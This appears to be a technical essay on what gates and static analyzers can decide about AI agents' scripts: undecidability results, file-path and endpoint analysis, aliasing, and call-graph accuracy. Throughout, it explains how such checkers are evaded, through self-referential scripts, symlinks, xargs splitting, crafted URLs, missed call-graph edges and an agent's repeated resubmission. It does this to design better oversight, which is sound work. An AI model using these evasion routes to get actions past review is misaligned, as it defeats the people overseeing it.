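In general, for any program M and input *w*, consider a script that reads a number *n* and does the following:

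1. Simulate M on *w* for *n* steps.
2. If M has stopped by then, touch `notes.txt`.

This is a variant of Pérez-Acle's construction, which used programs that return 1 instead of touching a file. The simulation has a fixed number of steps, so LOOP can express it, and the script stops on every input. If M stops after 5,000 steps, the script touches the file for every *n* from 5,000 up. If M never stops, the script never touches it. So if a procedure could tell whether any given script that always stops touches `notes.txt` on some input, it would solve the halting problem.

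The same script shows that equivalence is undecidable. The script behaves like one that does nothing exactly when M never stops, so no procedure can always tell whether two scripts in this language behave alike.

The reviewer's task is much easier for a single run. If *n* comes from `config.json` and is set to 1,000 there, the reviewer can run the script with that number and see what it does. It is therefore decidable whether the script will touch `notes.txt` in this run, though not whether it may do so on some machine. So a gate that checks one run at a time can benefit from a language in which every script stops, as long as the run is short enough to simulate.

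### Two counters

Removing nearly everything except unrestricted loops from a language doesn't remove the limit, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. He studied programs with only two variables, called counters, each holding a whole number from 0 up. A program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and jump to another line depending on whether it is 0. Minsky showed that such programs can simulate any Turing machine.

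The simulation stores the tape as two numbers. It splits the tape at the cell the machine is reading and treats each half as a binary number whose last digit is the cell nearest the split. Adding a 0 to the end of a half doubles its number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds 1. Removing the last digit halves the number and rounds down. The program needs a couple of spare counters to do the doubling and halving.

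A program can reduce four counters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to one by storing the number 2^*a* · 3^*b* · 5^*c* · 7^*d*. If *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and the others are 0, the number is 12. Adding 1 to *b* means multiplying by 3, which gives 36. To see whether *c* is 0, the program checks whether the number is divisible by 5. It uses the second real counter for the arithmetic. To multiply by 3, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first real counter and adds 3 to the second.

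These simulations are extremely slow, but they still make the halting problem undecidable for programs with two counters. It is also undecidable whether such a program ever reaches an instruction that touches `notes.txt`. Both questions are decidable for programs with only one counter.

A reviewer can't assume a language is safe just because it looks primitive. Removing strings, functions and even multiplication doesn't make scripts predictable if they can still count without limit and loop until a condition holds.

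The table shows what a checker can decide in each language. The second column is about whether a script stops on a given input.

| Language | Does it stop? | May it touch `notes.txt` on some input? | Do two scripts behave alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops; only addition, subtraction and comparison | always | decidable | decidable |
| No loops; multiplication as well | always | undecidable | undecidable |
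| Number of repetitions fixed when a loop starts (LOOP) | always | undecidable | undecidable |
| Two counters and free jumps | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any language, with at most *m* bits of memory | decidable | decidable | decidable |

The last row contains the only decidable answers for a language with unrestricted loops, and their procedures may need on the order of 2^*m* steps or more. The next-to-last row also applies to Python and the shell if we ignore the limits of real machines. The first row doesn't cover operations that build file names from pieces of text, which need a separate analysis.

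### How often do hard cases turn up?

Few of Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs ever performed the forbidden operation, and a test of 128 steps caught all of those. Shorter tests missed more violations in longer programs, but among the longest, the share they missed fell quickly as the tests grew:

| Steps in the test | Share of violations missed in 24-instruction programs |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
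| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | 0% |

For every program length, the median violation occurred between steps 2 and 6, and the latest in the whole sample occurred at step 123. Among all programs of up to four instructions, every violation occurred by step 6. The results for five-state Turing machines seem similar, since only about one in 14 million needed its own proof.

The result was very different when Pérez-Acle wrote programs against particular checkers. For each of eight checkers, he generated scripts a few hundred characters long, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Each script was designed to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker that simulated each script for the full time was right about all eight of its scripts. The other seven checkers were wrong about every script written against them. They included one that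 searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that simulated half of the permitted time. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the half-time checker gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the script performed the forbidden operation at step 515.

An agent's scripts are seldom written to defeat a checker, but they aren't random either. A random program rarely does a long computation and then something important, because most random loops either end quickly or never end. Useful scripts often do. The log script may need billions of steps to compress the logs before it contacts a host, so a 128-step test would reveal nothing about the upload. We also can't infer much about agents from the low share of violations among random programs, because that share depends on how often randomly chosen instructions include the forbidden one and the program reaches it.

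Agents may also find a checker's mistakes without looking for them. When the checker rejects a script, the agent usually submits another version. Suppose a checker misses 1% of harmful versions, and an agent keeps rewriting a script that would do some harm the agent hasn't noticed. If the mistakes are independent, at least one of 100 versions has a 63% chance of passing. The versions will resemble one another, so the chance could be much lower, but it could also be higher if the agent learns from each rejection which features to avoid.

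## When can the files a script touches be worked out in advance?

To find out which files a script may touch, an analyzer needs to work out only the paths, not everything the script computes. How hard this is depends mainly on how the script names the paths. The table lists cases from easiest to hardest. In each case, the analyzer has to determine whether the script could touch a path outside an allowed set on at least one machine.

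| How the script names files | Decidable? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, no branches | yes | one pass through the text |
| Fixed names, with branches that test whether files exist | yes | exponential in the number of tests |
| Patterns such as `logs/*.log` | yes | exponential in the length of the policy |
| Names built by joining and replacing strings, with only pattern tests on the results | yes | doubly exponential |
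| The same, but the script also tests whether two built strings are equal | no | |
| Code that the script generates as it runs | no | |

The first five rows cover scripts without loops. These cases are easy if the checker has all the data for the coming run, because it can then compute every file name. The answers also depend on the checker knowing what each command does with a path, and on each path leading to the file it appears to name. Both conditions often fail.

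### Fixed names and branches

Line 1 of the log script is the easiest case, since its only path is `build/cache.tmp`. Building the path from `build/ca` and `che.tmp` doesn't make the analysis harder, because an analyzer can join two known strings.

When a script has branches, the analyzer can list the names from both sides. Suppose a script deletes `build/cache.tmp` if that file exists and `build/cache.old` if it doesn't. Both names are in the may set, and neither is in the must set. The list is too long only if some branch can never run, for example because it requires the same file to exist and not to exist. To rule out such branches, the analyzer must work out which combinations of test results are possible. Finding a combination that leads to a given line is a form of Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete, but solvers are quick on most cases that come up in practice.

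Tests on files also depend on one another, since `build/cache.tmp` can't exist unless `build` is a directory. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes how CoLiS, a project that analyzed the Debian operating system's installation scripts, dealt with this. The project represented the disk as a tree with file names on its edges, using a logic that can express, for instance, that two trees are identical except at the name `cache.tmp`. A procedure can decide every statement in this logic, so file tests remain decidable even though a directory could contain anything.

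### Patterns

A *regular language* is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The automaton reads a string once from left to right, has a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in one of certain states. File patterns describe regular languages. In the shell, an asterisk doesn't match a slash, or a dot at the start of a name, so `logs/*.log` corresponds to the regular expression

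`logs/[^./][^/]*\.log`

This means `logs/`, then one character that is neither a dot nor a slash, then any number of characters other than slashes, then `.log`.

Suppose the policy allows everything in `logs/` except `logs/audit.log`. To check whether the pattern stays within the policy, a gate can do the following:

1. Build an automaton that accepts the script's paths.
2. Build an automaton that accepts the allowed paths, then swap its accepting and rejecting states so that it accepts the forbidden ones.
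3. Make a graph whose points are pairs of states, one from each automaton, with an arrow for every character that both could read next.
4. Search the graph for a route from the starting pair to a pair in which both automata accept.

If there is no such route, every path that fits the pattern is allowed. If there is one, the characters along it spell a path that is not allowed, in this case `logs/audit.log`, which the gate can report to the agent. The search always finishes because the graph is finite. For example, automata with 50 and 200 states give at most 10,000 pairs.

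Step 2 takes the most computation. Swapping the states works only if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one next state for a given character, and making an automaton deterministic can make it enormous. For example, the pattern `*a` followed by 19 question marks, each of which matches any one character, describes names whose twentieth character from the end is an a. A nondeterministic automaton needs about 21 states for this pattern, but a deterministic one has to track which of the last 20 characters were a's, which takes about a million states. In general, inclusion between regular expressions is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable with a modest amount of memory but may take exponential time.

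Only the policy's automaton has to be deterministic, though. The gate's designer writes the policy, and if the designer keeps it simple, an agent can't slow the check down much by using awkward patterns.

Regular languages can also express exceptions, as in the version of line 2 that skips `audit.log`. The set of names that match `logs/*.log`, except `logs/audit.log`, is still regular, so an analyzer that records this set can accept the script.

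*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts an agent can load for a task. The analyzer would replace each path with a regular expression, over-approximate the effects of every script, and compare them with the capabilities the skill declares.

A gate that has a listing of `logs/` can compare each name with the pattern, without using automata. The shell resolves a pattern by searching the directory while the script runs, as Greenberg and Blatt (2019) explain in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, so the gate has to update its listing if an earlier line creates or deletes logs.

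### Joining and replacing strings

If line 2 wrote a separate compressed file for each log instead of a single archive, it would name each file by replacing `logs/` with `archive/` and adding `.gz`. Applying such changes to a regular language gives another regular language, here the one for `archive/*.log.gz`, so an analyzer can track the set of possible names from line to line.

This method loses information when a script uses an unknown string twice. *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers* (Lin and Barceló, 2015) gives the example of a string *y* that consists only of a's or only of b's. If *x* is two copies of *y*, *x* can't be `ab`. An analyzer that treats the copies as independent counts `ab` as possible, because the first copy might be `a` and the second `b`, so it raises a false alarm if `ab` is a forbidden path.

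To avoid such mistakes, an analyzer has to reason about equations between strings. Consider this test, where `x` comes from a data file:

```python
if "a/" + x == x + "/a":
    os.remove("notes.txt")
```

The condition holds if `x` is `a`, `a/a`, `a/a/a` and so on, so the script may delete the file. The condition can never hold if we change its last string to `"/b"`, because the left side then always has one more `a` than the right. Trying values of `x` one by one would never prove this.

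Such conditions are *word equations*. Gennady Makanin proved in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether any given word equation has a solution, as *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) recounts. Wojciech Plandowski later showed that polynomial memory is enough, and Artur Jeż found a simpler proof, according to *The Satisfiability of Extended Word Equations* (2018). The problem may be easier than this memory bound suggests, since *Finding All Solutions of Equations in Free Groups and Monoids with Involution* (2014) reports that experts believe it is NP-complete. Polynomial memory is still enough when the strings must also match given patterns.

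Scripts also compare the lengths of strings, for example to cut a name down to 20 characters. As of October 2026, nobody knew whether word equations remain decidable when the lengths of the strings must also satisfy linear conditions. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (Ciobanu, Gray and Levine, 2026) calls this a major open question and notes its practical importance for security analysis. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1968 how to translate this problem into polynomial equations in whole numbers. A proof that the problem is undecidable would therefore also be a new proof that no procedure can decide whether each such polynomial equation has a solution.

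Replacement makes the problem undecidable. The following script has no loops of its own and always stops:

```python
import os
s = open("code.txt").read()
if s and set(s) <= set("123"):
    top = s.replace("1", "a").replace("2", "ab").replace("3", "bba")
    low = s.replace("1", "baa").replace("2", "aa").replace("3", "bb")
    if top == low:
        os.remove("notes.txt")
```

A script might read a string of 1s, 2s and 3s, translate it in two ways by replacing each digit with a fixed text, and delete `notes.txt` if the translations agree. They agree for `3231`, since both are `bbaabbbaa`. With other replacement texts there may be no such string, and no procedure can always tell whether there is one. Deciding this is the correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Lin and Barceló derive their undecidability result from it, and they show that checking for solutions remains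 undecidable even if the only replacements allowed are those that erase certain characters.

Lin and Barceló also found a large class of decidable cases, which they call the *straight-line fragment*. A script in this class defines each string once, by joining or transforming earlier strings, and tests the results only against patterns. Suppose a script reads a folder name *d* and a file name *f*, builds the path *d*`/`*f*, and deletes that file. The policy forbids everything under `secrets/`. The procedure starts with an automaton that accepts the forbidden paths. There are finitely many pairs of states the automaton can be in just before and just after it reads the slash between *d* and *f*. Each pair gives one regular condition on *d* and another on *f*.

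If *d* came from a replacement, the procedure works backwards to a condition on the original string. This is possible because the strings that a replacement turns into members of a regular language also form a regular language. The procedure continues until the only conditions left are on the script's inputs, then checks whether any strings satisfy them.

A script that doubles a string thirty times produces a path with about a billion pieces. In the worst case, the problem needs exponential memory and doubly exponential time. Polynomial memory is enough under a restriction that still covers all of Lin and Barceló's examples of attacks on web pages. Their procedure can also handle conditions on lengths and tests that two strings differ, so it can tell whether `top` and `low` in the script above ever differ, but not whether they are ever equal. Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2023) later found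 a decidable class that contains the straight-line one.

If a script builds file names in a loop, no analyzer can always work out exactly which files it will touch. This is because two strings that a loop can lengthen, shorten and compare with the empty string work like two counters, which are enough to simulate any program. An analyzer can still over-approximate by recording a set that includes every name the script could build and possibly some it couldn't. For a loop that keeps adding an `a`, it can record that the loop may add any number of a's.

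The shell also transforms strings without any visible function call. Greenberg and Blatt describe four stages, in which the shell substitutes values for variables and similar expressions, splits the result into words, expands file patterns, and removes quotation marks. If the variable `f` contains `old notes.txt`, the command `rm $f` deletes two files, `old` and `notes.txt`, whereas `rm "$f"` deletes one. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script for the game platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about expansion. The script deleted everything that matched a variable followed by `/*`, so when the variable was empty, it deleted everything on the disk that the user was allowed to delete. An analyzer that tracked the variable's possible values, including the empty string, could have caught this.

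### Code generated during the run

If a shell command contains a Python program whose text is fixed, an analyzer can treat the program as another script. If the text depends on unknown data, the analyzer has to assume that the program may touch any path the user's account can reach. Reading the data beforehand helps, but the analyzer then has to deal with whatever program it finds there, which may be as hard to analyze as any other.

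Some ordinary commands also run other commands. `xargs`, for example, takes words from its input and passes them to a command as arguments. Consider

`find logs -name '*.log' | xargs gzip`

The command it runs is always `gzip`, but the files are harder to work out than with a pattern because `xargs` splits its input at spaces. If `logs/` contains a file called `x notes.txt y.log`, then `gzip` receives three names, one of which is `notes.txt`, and it replaces that file with a compressed copy. An analyzer that assumed one argument per file would miss this.

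### Why a path is not yet a file

The log script's paths are relative, so they depend on the directory the script runs in. A script can also change that directory. For example, a script might run `cd build` and then `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current directory. If `build` doesn't exist, the first command fails, but the shell normally continues and deletes the contents of the wrong directory. Setting the shell's `-e` option makes the script stop when `cd` fails.

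A path may also contain `..`, which means the parent directory. The path `logs/../notes.txt` starts with `logs/` but leads to `notes.txt`. A gate can reject such paths or resolve them before comparing them with the policy.

Symbolic links are harder to deal with. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, and most programs that open it get the file at that path. Suppose `logs/app.log` is a link to the user's private login key. If the compression tool follows links, line 2 copies the key into the archive and line 3 uploads it, even though every path in the script passes the check. Line 1 is safer because deleting a link doesn't delete its target, but if `build` is a link to another directory, line 1 deletes `cache.tmp` in that directory.

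A hard link gives a file a second name, equivalent to the first. If a script writes to the file under one name, programs that read it under the other name see the change. No analysis of the script's text can reveal that both names refer to the same file. A gate with access to the disk can check by following symbolic links and comparing the numbers the operating system uses to identify files.

Even then, another process could replace a log with a link between the check and the run. Becker and colleagues assume that no other process interferes, which is reasonable for finding bugs but not for stopping an attacker. The operating system can avoid the problem by checking the file when a program opens it, as sandboxes do.

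### Why every command needs a specification

A script's text doesn't show what `rm` or `gzip` does. These are separate programs in various languages, often without source code at hand, so an analyzer needs a specification for each one. The specification also has to cover options. Plain `rm` deletes a file but fails on a directory, while `rm -r` deletes the directory and everything in it (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, *Caruca*, 2025).

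People used to write these specifications by hand. Caruca, a system by Lamprou and colleagues, derives them from observed runs. First, a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) turns a command's manual into a structured list of its options and argument types. Caruca then generates many ways of calling the command and pairs them with different states of the disk, in which a path might lead to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or nothing. For `rm` this gives 8,749,056 combinations. Caruca runs each one in a sandbox, records the system calls and the changes to files, and summarizes the results as conditions and effects. For example, if the path leads to a file, `rm` removes it and reports success.

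By default, Caruca tries up to four options at once. In a sample of more than 49,000 shell scripts from GitHub, over 99.99% of commands had four or fewer options, and 65% had none. Even with this limit, Caruca would take more than a day on 24 of 120 commands, though it would take under an hour on 80.

The specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that also had handwritten specifications. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that Caruca doesn't create. Lamprou and colleagues also gave the specifications to Shseer, a static analyzer that tracks how a script changes the disk and looks for bugs such as the accidental deletion of a system directory. Shseer found the bug in each of 12 test scripts.

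Lamprou and colleagues also report that Caruca's tests cover 97.8% of the commands in the GitHub sample. For this figure, they treat two calls as equivalent if the only differences are in things like paths, text arguments or the number of files. Only 10% matched exactly. The researchers point out that ignoring the text is fine for `echo`, which prints it, but not for `xargs`, which may run it.

For a gate, the bigger problem is that the runs may not reveal every file a command can touch. Caruca doesn't vary environment variables, so it would miss that `sort` puts temporary files in the directory set by `TMPDIR`. Its disk states don't include symbolic links. An analyzer that applies the specifications perfectly can still miss a violation if they omit the file access that causes it.

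### Debian's installation scripts

The CoLiS project tested static analysis on real shell scripts. Debian packages can include scripts that run with full administrator rights when a user installs, upgrades or removes the package. Becker and colleagues collected 28,814 of these scripts, averaging 15 lines each, from 12,592 packages.

Their tools translate each script into a simpler language with precisely defined behaviour. A *symbolic interpreter* then runs the translation on a description of many possible disks instead of one actual disk. When it reaches an `rm` command, it considers the case where the file exists and is removed, and the cases where the command fails and changes nothing. It produces a formula relating the disk before the run to the disk afterwards. The researchers proved that the interpreter over-approximates what the translated script can do within a fixed number of loop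 repetitions, but it doesn't model file permissions or links within paths, so the tools can still miss bugs.

One bug was in the `rancid-cgi` package. Its script tries to delete `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`, and the analysis showed that this fails if that path is a directory.

The whole collection took about half an hour on a machine with 40 processor threads, with a limit of 60 seconds per script. The translation worked for 77% of the scripts. The project then tried nine scenarios for each package, such as a first installation or an upgrade:

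| Outcome | Scenarios | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed completely | 45,456 | 40% |
| Analyzed in part | 13,149 | 12% |
| Not analyzed | 54,723 | 48% |

Undecidability had little to do with these failures. About 71% came from commands or options that the tools didn't support, and 28% from scripts they couldn't translate. File patterns were one of the main obstacles to translation, so line 2 of the log script would probably have failed here, although patterns are decidable in theory.

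Most of the scripts were also simple. Only 3,008 had a variable whose value changed, and none had recursive functions. About 2,300 had a `while` loop, but 93% of these loops just went through a list of a package's files. Scripts written by agents may be less simple, since many of the shell calls that Mak and colleagues studied contained loops or branches.

Between 2016 and 2019, the project reported 152 bugs to Debian. Simple checks of the text found 95 of them, including scripts that didn't set the `-e` option, and symbolic execution found only five. By the time of *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* (2022), Debian's developers had fixed more than two thirds of the reported bugs. We can't judge from the five bugs how well symbolic execution would work as a gate, because these scripts had already been through Debian's own tests and nobody wrote them to deceive an analyzer.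 A gate would also have to handle the 48% of scenarios that the tools couldn't analyze.

### An exact answer for Puppet

Rehearsal, a tool that Rian Shambaugh, Aaron Weiss and Arjun Guha published in 2016, gives exact answers for a more restricted language, that of Puppet, a system for configuring computers. An administrator lists resources, such as packages, files and user accounts, and says which depend on which. Puppet may set them up in any order that respects these dependencies. If the administrator leaves out a dependency, the result can depend on the order. For example, Puppet might try to write a web server's settings before installing the package that creates their directory.

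Rehearsal checks whether running the resources in any permitted order gives the same result. It translates each resource into a short, loop-free program that works on known paths. Since only finitely many paths matter, a solver can always decide whether two orders leave the disk in the same state. Ten resources with no required order can run in 3,628,800 different orders, but the tool can skip any order that differs from one it has already checked only by swapping resources that don't affect each other.

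This shows what analysis a suitable language makes possible, although it answers a different question from whether a script stays within an allowed set of files. The method depends on knowing what each resource does to the disk. Puppet also lets administrators include arbitrary shell commands, and the earlier difficulties still apply to those.

### Listing the changes instead of predicting them

Several recent shell tools don't try to predict file effects. *NaSh* (2025) describes a shell in which a language model helps users write commands. The shell runs each command on an overlay, a temporary layer that records changes without altering the real files, and then shows a summary of every file the command added, deleted or modified. This needs no command specifications and also works for generated code. But the summary lists only changes, so it wouldn't show that a command had read a password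 file.

*Flowsh* (2026) uses an overlay as a gate for agents. After a command finishes, Flowsh compares the changed files with a policy before it applies the changes to the real disk. It detects changes to protected files even if the command made them through a symbolic or hard link. If the policy forbids some of the changes, the user gets a list of the affected files and a request for approval. This is close to the preview that Wu and colleagues recommended, except that the agent's command has already run on the overlay.

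An overlay can't simulate the log script's upload. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool that shows a shell script's effects as someone writes it, suggests holding such a request back and letting the user type in the expected reply. If the user typed 200, line 4 would stop after one attempt in the simulation.

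## When can the network endpoints a script contacts be worked out in advance?

Line 3 of the log script uploads the archive to a host whose name is in `config.json`. An *endpoint* is a place on the network that a script connects to, and how well a reviewer can predict it depends on where the script gets the name. Compare three versions of the line:

| Source of the host's name | Hosts the script may contact |
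|---|---|
| The script's own text | `logs.example.com` |
| `config.json`, which the gate freezes and shows to the reviewer | the host named in the frozen file |
| An earlier reply from a server | possibly any host |

If the host name is written in the script, an analyzer can read it there. If the script chooses among several fixed hosts, the analyzer lists them all. If the script joins the name from pieces, the string methods for file paths apply, but the analyzer must also split the finished address the way the network library does. For example, a script that builds the address `"https://" + name + ".example.com"` can contact hosts outside `example.com`. If `name` is `other.net/`, the result is `https://other.net/.example.com`, and the host is `other.net`.

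### Fixing the inputs before the analysis

A gate can turn the version with the configuration file into the version with a fixed name:

1. Copy `config.json` and show the copy to the reviewer.
2. In the script that the analyzer examines, replace the step that reads the file with the copy's contents.
3. Carry out every step that depends only on known values. Line 3 becomes "upload the archive to `logs.example.com`".
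4. Make the real run read the copy, and block any changes to it.

Computer scientists call steps 2 and 3 *partial evaluation*. Step 4 matters because another process might otherwise rewrite the file between the review and the upload. The gate can treat environment variables and command-line arguments the same way.

The result holds for one run, so the gate has to repeat the procedure if someone changes the host later.

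Fixing the inputs works for line 3 because the script does so little with the name after reading it. It doesn't help with the script that simulates a program M before touching `notes.txt`, because that script reads no data.

Jelly, a tool for JavaScript, uses a related idea. According to *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (2024), it first does trial runs of the code to collect actual values of variables, then uses them as hints in a static analysis. Unlike a frozen file, which contains exactly what the real run will read, the trial runs may miss values that the real run produces.

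### Hosts that a server chooses

Now suppose line 3 fetches the name of the upload host from `config.example.com`. The name isn't stored on the user's machine, so nobody can keep it from changing, and unless the script restricts it, the archive may go anywhere. The agent can prevent this by adding a line that compares the name with a list of three permitted hosts and stops the script if none match. The upload can then go only to those three.

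The phone apps studied in *Who you gonna call?* (Rapoport, Suter and colleagues, 2017) got most of the web addresses they requested from earlier server replies. The researchers used 20 Android apps for five minutes each and traced 1,241 of the 1,549 different addresses requested to such replies. For example, an app may ask an advertising broker for an advertisement and get back the address of an image. In the game Paper Toss, 323 of 324 addresses came from replies.

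The researchers also built a static tool, Stringoid, which pieces together addresses from the strings in an app's code. The apps contacted 369 domains, counting each domain once per app, and Stringoid found 85 of them. It also reported 515 domains that the apps didn't contact during the test. Some were in unused library code, such as login addresses for services the app didn't support, but others probably belonged to features that five minutes of use didn't reach.

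An agent's script is unlikely to show advertisements, so it may get a much smaller share of its addresses from replies. But the same problem arises if the script follows links or requests a download address from a service.

A network reply may also contain code. If a script downloads a program and runs it, the gate has no text of that program to analyze. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) lists this among the gaps in its scanner for agent skills. The scanner can recover code written as a fixed string, but not code that a script fetches from the network or constructs as it runs.

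### Network calls inside libraries

In a shell script, a reviewer can usually see `curl` followed by an address. In Python, the code that opens a connection is usually in a library, several calls away from the script. Libraries open files too, but scripts often do so directly with built-in functions such as `open`. Some library functions can open either a file or a connection, depending on their input. `read_csv` in the data library pandas reads a file if its argument is a path and contacts a host if its argument is a web address.

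To find these connections, an analyzer needs a *call graph*, which has a point for every function in the script and its libraries, and an arrow from *f* to *g* if *f* may call *g*. The gate marks the functions that open connections and looks for a route from the start of the script to any of them. If there is no route and the graph contains every possible call, the script never uses the network. If an arrow is missing, the gate can pass a script that uploads files.

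Drawing the arrows is difficult when functions are stored as values:

```python
actions = {"save": save_copy, "send": upload}
task = actions[choice]
task(archive)
```

The last line may call `upload` without naming it, so the analyzer has to work out which functions `task` could refer to. Platzer explains in *Lecture Notes on Alias Analysis* that an analyzer without this information has to allow for every function the call could conceivably reach.

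The possible values of a variable depend in turn on which functions run, since functions return values and change data. Analyzers therefore often work out both together. CPyGraph (Chen and Li, 2026) does this for Python. When it finds a call, it analyzes the called function's code, which may reveal new values and therefore new calls. It stops when nothing new appears.

A further difficulty is *aliasing*, which means that two names refer to the same object in memory:

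```python
settings = {"host": "logs.example.com"}
backup = settings
backup["host"] = "other.example.net"
upload(archive, settings["host"])
```

The archive goes to `other.example.net` because the second line gives the dictionary another name instead of copying it. An analyzer that looked only for changes made through the name `settings` would report the wrong host. Hard links cause the same problem for files.

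### Landi's theorem on aliasing

Analyzers often avoid evaluating hard conditions, such as the one in the Goldbach script, by assuming that either side of any branch may run. Even then, they cannot determine aliasing exactly.

William Landi proved in 1992 that no procedure can decide for every program whether two names *may* refer to the same object at a given point. He also proved that no procedure can even confirm every case in which they *must*. Both results apply to languages with branches, loops, objects created during the run, and objects that can refer to others of their own kind, as in a list or tree. G. Ramalingam published simpler proofs of both in *The undecidability of aliasing* (1994).

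Post's correspondence problem, which made string replacement undecidable, also provides a proof here. Take a program that builds a tree in which each node can have a child called a and a child called b. Two variables, `p` and `q`, start at the root. On each pass through a loop, the program takes one of three branches and moves both variables down the tree, creating any child that doesn't exist yet:

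| Branch | `p` moves along | `q` moves along |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, a, a |
| 2 | a, b | a, a |
| 3 | b, b, a | b, b |

If the program takes branches 3, 2, 3 and 1, both variables follow the route `bbaabbbaa` and refer to the same node. Since only one route leads from the root to each node, `p` and `q` are aliases exactly when their routes are the same. For some tables of moves, no choice of branches makes the routes equal, and no procedure can determine for every table whether such a choice exists.

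Suppose the program leaves the loop after at least one pass and continues like this:

```python
p.host = "logs.example.com"
q.host = "other.example.net"
upload(archive, p.host)
```

If `p` and `q` refer to different nodes, the archive goes to `logs.example.com`. If they refer to the same node, the second line overwrites the first, and the archive goes to `other.example.net`. A reviewer can confirm that the archive could go to `other.example.net` by trying longer and longer sequences of branches until one makes `p` and `q` refer to the same node. But no method can confirm that the archive always goes to `logs.example.com` in every case where that is true.

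### Reps's theorem on data flow

An analyzer also has to follow values through functions that a script calls more than once:

```python
def tidy(name):
    return name.strip()

main_host = tidy("logs.example.com")
test_host = tidy("other.example.net")
upload(archive, main_host)
```

If the analyzer merges the two calls, it concludes that `tidy` may return either host, so the upload may go to either. A *context-sensitive* analysis avoids this false alarm by matching each return with its call. A *field-sensitive* analysis matches each read with a write to the same field, so it doesn't treat a value stored under `user` as a possible value of `host`.

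An analysis can match calls with returns, and field stores with field loads, as pairs of brackets. In a graph of how values move through a program, an arrow into a function gets an opening parenthesis with the call's number, and the arrow back gets a closing one with the same number. Storing a value in a field opens a square bracket, and loading it from that field closes the bracket. A route counts as a real flow only if both its parentheses and its square brackets match. Checking for a route that satisfies either condition alone takes polynomial time.

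However, Reps proved in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* (2000) that no procedure can always decide whether some route satisfies both. The two kinds of brackets can overlap, as in `([)]`, so a checker needs separate stacks for open calls and open fields. The problem can be solved with one stack, but two stacks can store the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, much as Minsky's programs stored them in counters. Searching for a route through a graph can then encode any computation.

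### What tools do instead

Platzer describes a common over-approximation for aliasing, which treats all objects that one line of the program creates as a single object. A program has finitely many lines, so the analyzer has only finitely many objects to consider and always finishes. In the tree program, the analyzer would conclude that `p` and `q` may refer to the same node, because the same lines create nodes for both. It would then report that the archive may go to either host, which is a false alarm if the routes can never be equal.

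For data flow, tools usually replace the two bracket conditions with a condition that a single stack can check. The widely used Java tools WALA and Soot rely on this kind of bracket matching, according to *The Decidability and Complexity of Interleaved Bidirected Dyck Reachability* (2021). A program may have one route on which the parentheses match and another on which the square brackets match, but none on which both do. *Program Analysis via Multiple Context Free Language Reachability* (2024) points out that an over-approximation may then report a flow that can't happen. It proposes a method that finds only flows that satisfy both conditions, but not all of them. That makes it more useful for confirming violations than for approving scripts.

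A more detailed analysis can remove some false alarms. Chen and Li tested CPyGraph on small programs, using 1,020 true claims and 713 false ones about values, calls and other relations. The default analysis accepted all the true claims and 96 of the false ones. When it also distinguished calling contexts, statement order and paths, it still accepted all the true claims but only 54 of the false ones. These results are encouraging, but Chen and Li developed the tests together with the tool.

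### How accurate are call graphs in practice?

For call graphs, recall is the share of real calls that the graph contains, and precision is the share of the graph's calls that are real. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* reports that PyCG, an older tool for Python, has a precision of 99.2% but a recall of only about 69.9%. Low recall is especially harmful when a script reaches the network through a chain of several calls. If an analyzer has a 70% chance of finding each call, independently of the others, it finds every call in a chain of four only 24% of the time.

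PyCG does much better on small test programs than on real projects. Chen and Li report that, of the 112 small programs that come with PyCG, both PyCG and CPyGraph found every call in 103 and added no false calls in 111. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites a comparison with calls observed in 39 real projects, where PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the observed calls. Most of the missed calls were on built-in types, such as adding an item to a list, and matter little to a gate that checks for uploads.

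Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested a more relevant kind of mistake, in which an analyzer reports that a function can't be reached when it can. They used Joern, another analyzer, on two Python programs, then ran the programs to see whether the functions it marked as unreachable ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of 123 did. In Sublist3r, which looks for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 did. Two of the functions in asciinema make network requests, one to send data to a server and the other to open a web address. A gate that relied on Joern's graph would have ruled out both requests.

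These rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a handmade call graph. They do show which language features cause the trouble. The table counts the observed calls that were missing from Joern's graphs:

| How the program makes the call | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a method on an object held in a variable, attribute or parameter | 18 | 0 |
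| Enters or leaves a `with` block, which runs setup and cleanup functions | 16 | 0 |
| Reads a property, which looks like a stored value but runs a function | 13 | 0 |
| Uses a class that it passed around as a value | 7 | 11 |
| Creates an object, which runs the class's setup function | 7 | 2 |
| Resumes a generator, a function that pauses between results | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |

In asciinema, four of the missing calls accounted for nearly half of the unreachable functions. When a user types a subcommand such as `upload`, asciinema looks up a class stored as a value and runs it, much like the `actions` example. Adding three calls of this kind to the graph made 27 of the 113 functions reachable. Adding a fourth call, to a function passed as a parameter, made 23 more reachable.

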